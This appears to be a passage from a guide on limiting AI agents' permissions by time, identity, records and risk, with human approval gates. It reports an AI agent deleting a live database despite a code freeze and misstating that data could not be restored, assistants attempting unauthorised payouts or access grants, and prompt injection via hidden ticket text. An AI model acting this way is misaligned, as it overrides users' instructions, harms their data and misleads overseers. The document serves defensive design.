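| A job starts at 16:59 and needs ten more steps | It finishes after hours | It stops partway |
| A manager withdraws permission during a job | The job continues to its end | The job stops at its next call, if the check uses current permissions |
| A request from 16:50 waits in a queue until 02:00 | It runs at 02:00 if the check took place when it joined the queue | The check refuses it at 02:00 |

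Suppose an agent may work only until 17:00, and at 16:59 it starts a job that changes the prices of ten products, one every 40 seconds. If the software checks the time only at the start, the job ends just before 17:06, and six minutes after hours probably harm nobody. But the same check would also let a job run until morning. By mid-2025, Claude Opus 4 had coded for nearly seven hours on one project without help, according to Fortune (2025). If the software checks the time at every call, it stops the pricing job after two products and leaves the shop with two new prices and eight old ones.

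The operator can avoid both results by setting a last starting time:

last start = closing time − maximum run

Each job can run for at most 30 minutes, so the shop starts none after 16:30 to ensure that none is still running at 17:00. It loses half an hour of new jobs each day. The shop should still check every call, in case a job exceeds its maximum, and allow a short extra period for calls that finish or undo a change already under way.

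A limit on the length of each run needs a second limit, because an agent that stops after 30 minutes can start a new session and get another 30. Joshi and colleagues' limit on total active time prevents this. A limit on the number of calls is also useful, because an agent can make five calls or five thousand in half an hour.

When an agent's permission is withdrawn during a job, checking every call stops the agent only if the check uses current information. Many services accept an access token, a signed credential that they can verify without contacting the issuer. Suppose an agent receives a token at 10:00 that is valid for an hour, and a manager withdraws the agent's permission at 10:05. The token still works until 11:00, so an agent that makes a call every ten seconds could make 330 more calls.

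A revoked permission can keep working until the token expires, so a five-minute token limits the delay to five minutes. The agent then needs a new token twelve times an hour, and it has to stop soon after the service that issues them fails. Alternatively, the receiving service can check with the issuer on every call that the permission is still valid, which removes nearly all the delay but adds a network request each time. The extra request is worth it for refunds, since a model often takes seconds to produce a call anyway. A policy engine that copies the agent's permissions at the start of a session has the same delay as a long-lived token.

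If the software refuses the queued request at 02:00 and tries again at 09:00, the request passes the time check but is now 16 hours old. A colleague may have since refunded the order by hand, or the employee who made the request may have left the company. The agent should therefore read the order again, and the software should check the request against the employee's permissions as of 09:00.

The reverse case, a call made during operating hours that takes effect outside them, is easier to miss. For example, if an agent's email tool accepts a sending time, the agent could schedule a bulk email at 16:55 to go out at 03:00. A check on the clock alone would allow this, so the operator has to limit the sending time as an argument of the call.

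### The Replit incident: a freeze given as an instruction

All these checks depend on software to enforce the limit. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, relied on an instruction instead. He was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions, and he told the agent about a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent deleted the live database anyway. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

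SaaStr's own account gives two causes. The freeze consisted of repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters, which Replit had no way to enforce. The agent could also write to the live data during development, because the development and live versions of the application shared one database. Lemkin wrote afterwards that users of such services had no way to enforce a code freeze. According to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users, and lies* (2025), he added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

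The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he managed to. The Stack quoted Replit documentation that described a rollback covering database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

Most of the details come from Lemkin, who was an angry customer at the time, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact that the agent had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. The agent's explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking" is much weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason caused it.

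Replit responded by separating the two databases, improving its rollback and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application uses the production database, while the project editor keeps using the development one. Separating the databases limits what the agent can reach, not when it can act, and would have protected the records with or without a freeze. SaaStr noted that the planning mode still wouldn't enforce a code freeze.

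To enforce a freeze, the operator has to take away the agent's ability to make changes, for example by switching its database account to read-only. A policy engine can do the same for tool calls. In AWS's engine, as in Progent, forbid rules take precedence, so a single forbid rule can impose a freeze, much as a run-time request does in TRBAC. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, forbid rules also take precedence among the separate rules that depend on earlier calls in the session.

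A freeze that ends automatically at a set time can fail if the application doesn't supply the current time. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine ignores any rule that produces an error, so a forbid rule that depends on the missing time won't block the call. An error in a permit rule is safer, because the engine then refuses the call. The safest freeze has no conditions, and a named person removes it when the reason has passed.

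### Whether operating hours make an agent safer

Oracle's *Restricting Access to Resources Based on Time Frame* gives the usual reason for limiting access to business hours, which is that a bad actor's changes are more likely to go unnoticed at other times. It gives no data to support this. The same reasoning applies to an agent's mistakes, because staff who are at work can notice a fault and stop it.

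The objection to limiting agents to working hours is that staff may not be watching them even then. People in the building may be in meetings, and a wrong payment costs as much at noon as at midnight. Knight Capital lost $460 million during the trading day, while its employees were at their desks.

The value of restricting an agent's operating hours depends on how the damage from a fault grows and whether another limit caps it. Suppose a fault makes a shop's refund agent issue an undeserved $100 refund every five minutes, or $1,200 an hour. In the daytime, somebody notices after an hour. If the fault begins at 22:00 and nobody looks until 08:00, the shop loses $12,000, so stopping the agent at night would save a lot of money. But if refunds are capped at $2,000 over any 24 hours, the night's loss is at most $800 more than the daytime loss. Operating hours therefore help most where no other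 limit stops damage from accumulating, for example when an agent sends emails or edits records. They add almost nothing against a single irreversible act, which is over before anybody can respond.

Restricting an agent to daytime hours also adds nothing if nobody is watching it then. An operator can instead tie the agent's permissions to a person's presence. For example, a trigger like those in TRBAC could enable the role that can issue refunds only when a supervisor's role is enabled. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between a role that the timetable allows and one that someone has activated, so the system can set the stricter condition that a supervisor has activated their role. Even then, a supervisor who has logged in may not be looking at the agent's work.

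Different operations can also have different hours. The refund agent could look up orders and draft replies all night, since neither changes anything, and issue refunds only while staff are there to catch a mistake. A customer who writes at 20:05 would then get an answer about the parcel that evening and the refund the next day.

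## Limits on whose behalf an agent acts and whose records it touches

The refund agent may act only for the customer in the conversation. That one rule combines three limits, and an agent can keep to two of them while breaking the third:

- **Instruction:** who can tell the agent what to do.
- **Authority:** whose permissions the agent uses when it makes a tool call.
- **Records:** whose data the call can read or change.

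When a customer asks an agent to refund her order, she gives the instruction and the order record is hers, but the agent acts on the shop's authority, because customers can't take money out of the shop's account. When a support worker asks an agent to correct a customer's address, the instruction comes from the worker and the record belongs to the customer.

A login identifies only who is giving the instruction. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and that an operator may offer a tool that a particular user has no right to use.

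### Which customers the agent serves at all

The shop can also restrict the agent to certain groups of customers:

- **Region:** only customers in countries whose refund rules the shop has written into its policy engine.
- **Tier:** ordinary customers but not business accounts, which have their own contracts.
- **Vulnerability:** nobody whom a mistake would hurt unusually badly, such as a customer in serious debt.

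The host program should check the customer's account before it first calls the model, and pass everyone outside the group to staff. Under default deny, that includes customers whose account doesn't list a region. The shop also has to define each group by an exact field. "Region" could mean the delivery address, the billing address or the place the customer is writing from, and these differ for a customer from Munich who writes from a hotel in Madrid.

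Vulnerable customers are the hardest group to define, because the shop often has no record that they are vulnerable. A customer might mention that her husband, who placed the order, has just died. A model can notice this where a database check can't, but it can also be wrong, so it should be able to pass a customer to a person but not to return an excluded customer to the agent. A mistaken transfer then makes the customer wait, which still matters if the shop has too few staff to answer her. Where the shop does have a record, the host program needs only a yes or no from it, and the model doesn't need the reason.

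### The confused deputy

A customer whom the agent serves may still use the agent's authority to reach somebody else's records. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named this problem, using an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. To let the compiler write this file, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in the directory, which also held the company's billing records.

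Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file without having permission to write to it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that checking file names would not have solved this, because the programmers couldn't list every sensitive file in advance and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

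Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file but couldn't pass one for the billing file, because he didn't have one.

The refund agent can make the compiler's mistake. Customer 311 asks about order 5513, which belongs to customer 208:

1. The model proposes a call to look up order 5513.
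2. The order service checks the agent's credential, which covers every order in the shop, and returns the record.
3. The agent tells customer 311 where customer 208 lives, and may refund the order as well.

This can happen without a hidden instruction or even bad intent, since customer 311 may have mistyped her own order number, 5512. The shop also can't count on the model to object. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

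### Why the customer's identity must come from the login

One remedy is to check that the order belongs to the customer, but whether this works depends on where the check gets the customer's number. Suppose the tool takes two arguments, `look_up_order(order, customer)`, and customer 311 writes that she is customer 208 and wants to know about order 5513. The model fills in both numbers from her message. The database lists order 5513 under customer 208, so the check passes, even though both numbers came from the person it was meant to restrict.

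As with the filtered order query, the customer's number has to come from the login, so the tool should take only the order number as input. The model can still call the tool with order 5513, but the call fails no matter what customer 311 has written.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, which are common software for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised unless the developer adds a check. Stripe's toolkit passes on the customer, amount and payment that the model wrote. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

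Mellafe Zuvic then gave LangChain a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on the operator's list. In a simulated payment service, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten of its trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. Both are cheap models that a shop might choose for a busy help desk. Across 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted unauthorised calls in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for the flagships.

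A fixed list works for a merchant with one payout account. A shop with thousands of customers needs the host program to build a new list for every conversation, containing only the customer identified by the login.

This protection fails if the login lets in the wrong person. Many shops let people buy without an account, and an order number is weak proof of identity because anyone who finds a delivery slip may know it. The shop can send a one-time code to the email address on the order. Ordinary software should check the code so that nobody can talk the model into accepting a wrong one.

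People sometimes need limited access to records they don't own. Someone expecting a gift, for example, has a good reason to ask where it is but no claim to the refund. The shop can list the recipient on the order under a separate role that gives access only to the delivery status.

### The overlap of two sets of permissions

An employee who uses an assistant at work already has permissions in the company's systems. The usual rule is that an agent acting for a user can do only what both of them can do:

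P(agent for user) = P(agent) ∩ P(user)

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, follows an invented employee, Emily, who wants to view a dashboard. To put numbers on her case, say that Emily can view 40 of her company's 900 dashboards and delete five of them, while the assistant can view all 900 and delete none. The company could give the assistant access in three ways:

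| Arrangement | What the assistant can do for Emily | Whose name is in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | View 40 dashboards | The assistant's and Emily's |
| Emily's full account | View 40 and delete five | Emily's |
| Shared service account | View 900 | The service account's |

**A shared service account** is the easiest to set up because one credential covers everybody's requests. It also lets each employee reach whatever the assistant can reach, which is the confused deputy problem again. Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. A tester seeking access to a dashboard mentioned that its owner was away and the deadline was the next day, and within seconds the assistant tried to grant the access itself. With a shared administrator's account, it would have succeeded, and the log would have shown an ordinary change by an administrator without identifying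 who wanted it.

Giving an assistant **the user's full account** keeps employees out of each other's data, but it also grants powers that no task needs and hides that an agent is acting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the second fault causes the harm. An agent logs in to a medical portal with a physician's basic credentials, so the portal gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment that it can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the standard warning at the end. A permissions check would have found no fault, because the physician was entitled to read the whole record. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have asked for a human review.

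South and colleagues want an outside service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent is acting for, and what that person has allowed. They propose a signed credential that carries this information, along with the agent's known limits. They did not test whether services would act on the extra information.

**Overlap** is the best default of the three, but applied literally it would stop the refund agent from working. Customers don't have permission to issue refunds, so the overlap wouldn't include that permission.

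Two formal definitions of the confused deputy are too broad because they also cover legitimate actions. In *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), the problem occurs when a user's request leads a deputy to use a privilege that the user lacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a similar condition and gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everybody's salaries. Both definitions fit that example, but they also fit every legitimate refund that an agent issues at a customer's request. The *Proof-of-Continuity* definition even fits Hardy's compiler when it updates its own statistics file because a user has run it.

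The shop can resolve this by listing the operations, such as issuing refunds, that the agent performs on the shop's authority. The customer needs only the right to request these operations, and the agent can perform them only on that customer's orders. The shop's caps and approval rules still apply.

### What the OAuth standards record and what they leave open

A service can apply the overlap only if it can identify both parties. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token and sends it with each request. Two additions to OAuth let the token carry more detail.

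**Token exchange.** Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), specify how a program can trade one token for another. For the refund agent it could work like this:

1. Customer 311 logs in, and the host program receives a token for her.
2. The host sends this token and the agent's own token to the authorization server, which issues credentials.
3. If the server's policy allows it, the server returns a new token that contains both identities.
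4. The agent's call carries the new token, and the order service reads both identities from it.

The main fields of the new token might be:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-311",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "order-service",
  "scope": "orders.read"
}
```

Here `sub` is the customer, `act` is the agent acting for her, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `scope` is what the token allows. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, in contrast to impersonation, where the token identifies only the customer and the service can't tell the agent from her. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, so its unavoidable drawback is that the service's log doesn't name the agent.

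Jones and colleagues leave the trust model and the policy to each organisation, so a server could put both names on a token that allows everything the customer can do. Somebody still has to write the code that works out the overlap between their permissions. Cancelling the customer's original token also doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, which adds another delay when the shop withdraws permission.

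**Rich Authorization Requests.** The scope `orders.read` doesn't specify which orders. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), let an application ask for a particular action on a particular resource. In one of their examples, an application wants to read a medical record but doesn't know its number. The user picks the record, and the token comes back with the identifier of that one patient. A request for the refund agent could be:

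```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-5512"
}
```

In this format, a request that lists several values in several fields covers every combination of them, so someone writing one by hand can ask for more access than they intended. A request for "read" and "write" on "contacts" and "photos" includes permission to write to the contacts. An application that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects.

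Rich Authorization Requests also have no standard way to compare two requests and find which allows more, because the meaning of the fields depends on the service. Progent's solver could compare its rules because they were all in one language. Each type of Rich Authorization Request needs its own comparison code, so an operator can't use one program to work out the overlap for every service.

Two draft proposals from 2026 would fill some of the gaps. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let an application look up which fields a service expects. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards don't consistently represent an agent acting for a person, so companies fall back on their own conventions. It would require every token issued for this purpose to list separately which application is connecting, which person gave the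 authority and who is using it.

Neither existing standard determines what Emily may delegate. As Vuppala writes, her organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it. A valid token also isn't evidence that Emily asked for a particular action, because a call that the assistant makes in response to hidden text in a document carries the same token as one she requested. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the check to combine a record of who passed authority to whom with a record of where the content behind the call came from.

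### A shared channel

The overlap rule assumes a single user. In a shared chat channel, several people can instruct the same agent, and all of them can read its answers. For example, a channel might have three members, Farah, Gil and Hana, of whom only Farah can open the team's budget.

If Gil asks for the budget, the agent should use his permissions and refuse. If Farah asks, the overlap allows the agent to read it, but an answer in the channel would also reach Gil and Hana. Anything the agent posts there has to be within

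P(agent) ∩ P(Farah) ∩ P(Gil) ∩ P(Hana).

This is the recipient rule from information-flow control, and in a channel with 200 members it leaves the agent little to post. Sending Farah the answer in a private message is usually better. It also keeps the answer from a contractor who joins the channel on Friday and scrolls back to Tuesday's posts, which the agent checked only against Tuesday's members.

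Changes to a system are harder to control than answers. Only the person asking needs permission for the change, but everyone in the channel can influence the model. Suppose Gil asks the agent to delete an old project, and the agent refuses because he lacks permission. An hour later Farah, who has permission, writes "fine, go ahead" about a meeting. The model still has Gil's request in its context, so it proposes the deletion again, this time on Farah's authority. The chat platform has identified her correctly, and the overlap allows the call.

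The host program can prevent this by starting a fresh context for each person's request, but then the agent has no access to the earlier conversation. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use the whole thread to answer questions, but have Farah confirm the exact change before the agent deletes anything.

### A support worker with many customers

A support worker is a single user but has very broad permissions. Priya can open the records of all 50,000 customers because any of them may call. If the agent can open them too, the overlap between her permissions and the agent's still covers all 50,000, so restricting the agent to that overlap doesn't keep one customer's details out of a reply to another.

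Willison (2025) discusses an attack that security researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated against Atlassian's connector for AI agents. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains hidden instructions. When an employee uses an AI tool on the ticket, the tool follows those instructions with the employee's access and can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider reads it. As with EchoLeak, the overlap rule wouldn't stop the attack, because the employee is entitled to see the data.

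The shop needs to add the customer on the open ticket to the rule:

P(agent) ∩ P(Priya) ∩ records of the customer on the ticket

The support software supplies the customer's number from the ticket Priya has opened, so an attacker's ticket gives the agent access only to the attacker's own records. When Priya opens the next ticket, the host program should start a new session with an empty context. Otherwise, the agent could repeat the previous customer's address.

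Some legitimate work involves many customers. If twenty people report the same fault in their kettles, Priya may want to know whether all the kettles came from one batch. The shop can give her a second agent that searches every ticket but has no tool for writing to customers. She can read its findings and decide what to tell each customer.

### Asana's leak between customers

Even a correct rule fails if the software can return data without applying it. Asana sells project-management software to many organisations and has to keep their data separate. It released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other programs, so that customers could query their Asana data through AI assistants. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, the server came out on 1 May 2025 with a fault that may have let users see other organisations' data. Asana found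 the fault on 4 June and took the server offline.

Asana told customers that a bug in its code caused the problem, not a hack. Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services, gives a more specific explanation and is the only source for it here. It says the server saved answers and reused them without checking again which tenant they belonged to. If that is right, one organisation could ask for its overdue tasks and pass every permission check, and the server could then give the saved answer to another organisation that asked the same question. To prevent this, the server has to store each answer under the tenant and the user as well as the question, and check all three before reusing it.

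Asana estimated that the fault affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data at risk included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files. UpGuard reported no sign that anybody had exploited the fault or viewed another organisation's data. The fault exposed only what each user of the MCP server could open, so an organisation whose only MCP user could open one project had much less at risk than one that had connected an administrator's account.

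Asana corrected the code and notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after it found the fault. In the meantime, its status page described the server as "undergoing maintenance", according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Asana offered customers logs of their users' activity, asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs, and had each organisation reconnect manually.

According to Asana, the current version of the server requires users to sign in with their own accounts and lets administrators block particular AI applications. These controls wouldn't stop a stored answer from reaching the wrong tenant. An operator can test for that fault by creating two trial organisations, putting a unique phrase in the records of each, and running the same query from both in quick succession. The separation has failed if either organisation's answer contains the other's phrase.

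## Risk levels and human approval

The refund agent's remaining rule holds every refund above $100 until a staff member approves it. The other five limits each examine one feature of a tool call, such as its amount or its time. A risk limit works out a level from all of them, and it has three possible answers instead of two:

risk(data, operation, money, time, user) → allow, ask or deny

A $90 refund might need no review for a customer of ten years but need one for an account opened an hour ago.

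An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies deny rules, then allow rules, and sends any action that matches neither to a person. This weakens default deny, because an operation that nobody has considered reaches a reviewer instead of being refused. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends refusing new actions that have no approval policy yet. That is safer, because a busy staff member shouldn't decide whether the agent can use a new operation.

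The $200 cap blocks a $250 refund before it reaches the approver, unless the shop lets an approval override the cap.

### Rating an action

Four factors cover most of what an operator needs to know:

- **Impact:** how much harm a wrong action does. A mistaken payment usually costs more than a mistake in a meeting summary.
- **Likelihood of error:** how often the agent gets this kind of action wrong. Vague instructions, complex tasks and text from outsiders all raise it.
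- **Reversibility:** whether anybody can undo the action.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the action uses or exposes personal or confidential data.

IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and counts reversibility and sensitivity as parts of impact. Its factors describe an agent's whole use case, so an operator still has to apply them to individual actions.

The obvious method is to score each factor and add up the scores. Suppose the shop scores each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and asks a person for approval whenever the total is 11 or more.

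| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reschedule a delivery after a vague request | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 | Ask |
| Permanently delete a closed customer account | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 | Allow |

A person reviews a delivery change that the shop could revise tomorrow, while the agent deletes the account without supervision. The deletion's low scores for error and sensitivity have offset its permanence. Multiplying likelihood by impact causes a similar problem, because a rare disaster (1 × 5) scores lower than a fairly common nuisance (3 × 2). Likelihood is the worst factor to use as an offset, because it is estimated from normal operation, and one injected instruction can make a rare error certain.

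A better rule sets a minimum risk level for dangerous combinations, such as "ask if irreversibility is 5 and impact is at least 3". Staff would then have to approve the deletion but not a routine reply. If the shop used the worst single factor to set the level, staff would have to approve every reply, because every email is irreversible. The total can still raise an action's level above the minimum, but a low total can't reduce it below that.

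### From ratings to checkpoints

Dayos, a company that automates office software, used a rating of this kind for its own IT requests. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, it scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
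| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | An engineer approves each fix |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

Dayos justifies automating tier 1 by saying that every action in it is reversible. That is doubtful for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the user may have copied the files by then. The user who confirms the action is also the one who requested access, so the confirmation catches misunderstandings but not abuse.

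In January 2026, Singapore's government announced the first version of its framework for AI agents, which the ministry responsible, MDDI, describes in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations that deploy them. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA recommends least-privilege access that lasts for a limited time or session, that the agent can't pass on, and that doesn't exceed the access of the person who authorises the agent. IMDA prefers fixed technical limits to instructions in a prompt, and suggests human review where the limits are less reliable.

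The framework calls for human approval at "significant checkpoints", which can include:

- **High-stakes actions,** such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- **Irreversible actions,** such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour,** such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Actions the user has chosen,** such as purchases above an amount that the user sets.

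Applied literally, the irreversible category would cover every email and payment. The shop makes an exception and allows refunds of up to $100 without human approval, which is reasonable because its caps limit the loss.

### A sound approval, step by step

Suppose the refund agent proposes a $150 refund on order 5512. A sound gate handles it like this:

1. The enforcement point holds the call and stores its exact arguments: the order, the amount and the card. It computes a digest of them, as the payment system in *Provable Authority* does.
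2. Ordinary software shows these details to a staff member, together with facts from the shop's own records, such as the delivery status and earlier refunds on the order.
3. The staff member signs in to an account that the agent can't use, and approves or rejects the refund.
4. The system records an approval that contains the digest, the approver's name, an expiry time and a unique number.
5. Before the refund runs, the enforcement point recomputes the digest, checks the expiry time and applies the other limits again. In one indivisible step, it marks the approval as used and releases the call.

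Without the digest, the agent could request approval for $150 and then send $195. Without single use, a retry could pay the customer twice. The expiry time can stop a refund approved on Monday from running on Friday even though the parcel turned up on Wednesday. The separate account matters most for agents that operate a web browser. If a staff member has logged in to the approval page in that browser, the agent can click "approve" itself.

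If nobody answers before the request expires, the gate should refuse. IMDA recommends denial by default when supervisors are unreachable.

IMDA also wants requests to be short and clear about the risk, without long logs, and suggests that approvers give a written reason for high-risk decisions. Approvers should be careful with the agent's own case for the refund, because a model can write a persuasive argument for a bad action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, removes the agent's explanations from what its automated reviewer reads, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). People can be persuaded too, so the shop should show the approver the customer's message and the delivery record before anything the agent wrote.

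**Commands that hide their effects.** Unlike a refund call, a shell command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever `setup.py` contains. If the digest covers only the command, the agent could edit the script after approval, so the digest should include the script too.

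**Approvals that last.** To save time, coding tools often relax the rule that each approval covers only one action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that Copilot CLI and Codex separate one-off approvals from broader permission for a session or longer. According to IMDA's case study, approval to edit files in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. This seems backwards, since a shell command can do more damage than a file edit. CodeBuddy does ask again when a later command looks suspicious, even if it matches an approved pattern. An approval that covers future actions is in effect an allow rule, and the operator should write it as carefully as one.

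### Second approvers

An operator can require two people to approve the largest actions, as the fictional company in *Provable Authority* does for large supplier payments. The two should use separate accounts, and neither should be the person who requested the payment. As with a single approver, the threshold has to apply to the total for each invoice, not to each payment.

A second approver protects well against one dishonest employee or one stolen password, but the protection against carelessness is less certain. If each approver independently catches 60% of bad payments, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. But if each assumes the other has checked the invoice, both may check less carefully, and the pair could catch fewer bad payments than one careful person would. Hiding the first decision until the second person has decided should help. Using two approvers takes at least twice as much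 staff time, which is practical for ten payments a month but not for fifty a day.

### What review costs

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes three minutes. If the operator sends 5% of the actions for review, a person spends 150 minutes a day on 50 requests. Reviewing 1% takes 30 minutes. Reviewing everything takes 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people.

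How many errors review catches depends on how well the risk rating identifies them. If 10 of the 1,000 daily actions are harmful, a random 5% sample would include one only every other day on average. Selecting actions with a good rating would include many more, but the operator still has to choose the threshold for review.

Anthropic's error rates for auto mode, its automated reviewer, show the trade-off. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the flagged actions, reduced the share of harmless actions flagged to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed to 17%. The next table applies these rates to the 1,000 actions, assuming that a person reviews every flagged action and judges it correctly.

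| Threshold | Actions reviewed | Reviewer time | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.4% false alarms) | 12 | 37 minutes | 1.7 a day |
| Low (8.5% false alarms) | 93 | 280 minutes | 0.7 a day |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 3,000 minutes | 0 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds about four hours of review a day and catches one more harmful action. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, the low threshold saves money only if that action would have cost the operator more than about $120. The rates are rough, because Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real actions, all by a coding agent.

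The same reasoning gives a threshold for refunds. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when

p × c × L > k

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the probability that the reviewer notices, L is the loss and k is the cost of the review. Three minutes at $30 an hour cost $1.50. If 1.5% of refunds are wrong and reviewers notice every wrong one, the break-even amount is $1.50 ÷ 0.015 = $100, which happens to be the shop's threshold. If reviewers notice only half, it rises to $200, the most that the agent can refund at all. The formula leaves out the delay to honest customers, which would raise the threshold further.

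### Approval fatigue and automation bias

The value of human approval therefore depends on how often reviewers notice problems. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering too many requests. Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may have rejected some because they disliked the design.

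Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code. People protecting their own files may do better than 13.6%, and so may a shop's staff with three minutes for each refund. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes didn't change during it.

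At a catch rate of 13.6%, the choice of threshold in the table makes little difference. Reviewers would stop 1.1 of the 10 harmful actions a day with the high threshold and 1.3 with the low one, which takes four extra hours.

Many users have also turned off some or all prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved actions that the software approved automatically, in some cases because the user had turned off all prompts.

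Reviewers can also have automation bias, which IMDA describes as the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has performed reliably. It can therefore affect even a rested reviewer with only one request to read. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted other instruments that they knew to be accurate. A person approving the actions of an agent that has been right 500 times is in much the same position.

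### Fewer prompts

The natural response to approval fatigue is to ask users less often, about more important things. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on actions that a model had picked out, and a third first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

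| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Time per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts didn't protect people better. The model in the automated arrangement flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them anyway. People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that somebody had already checked, but the study didn't test this.

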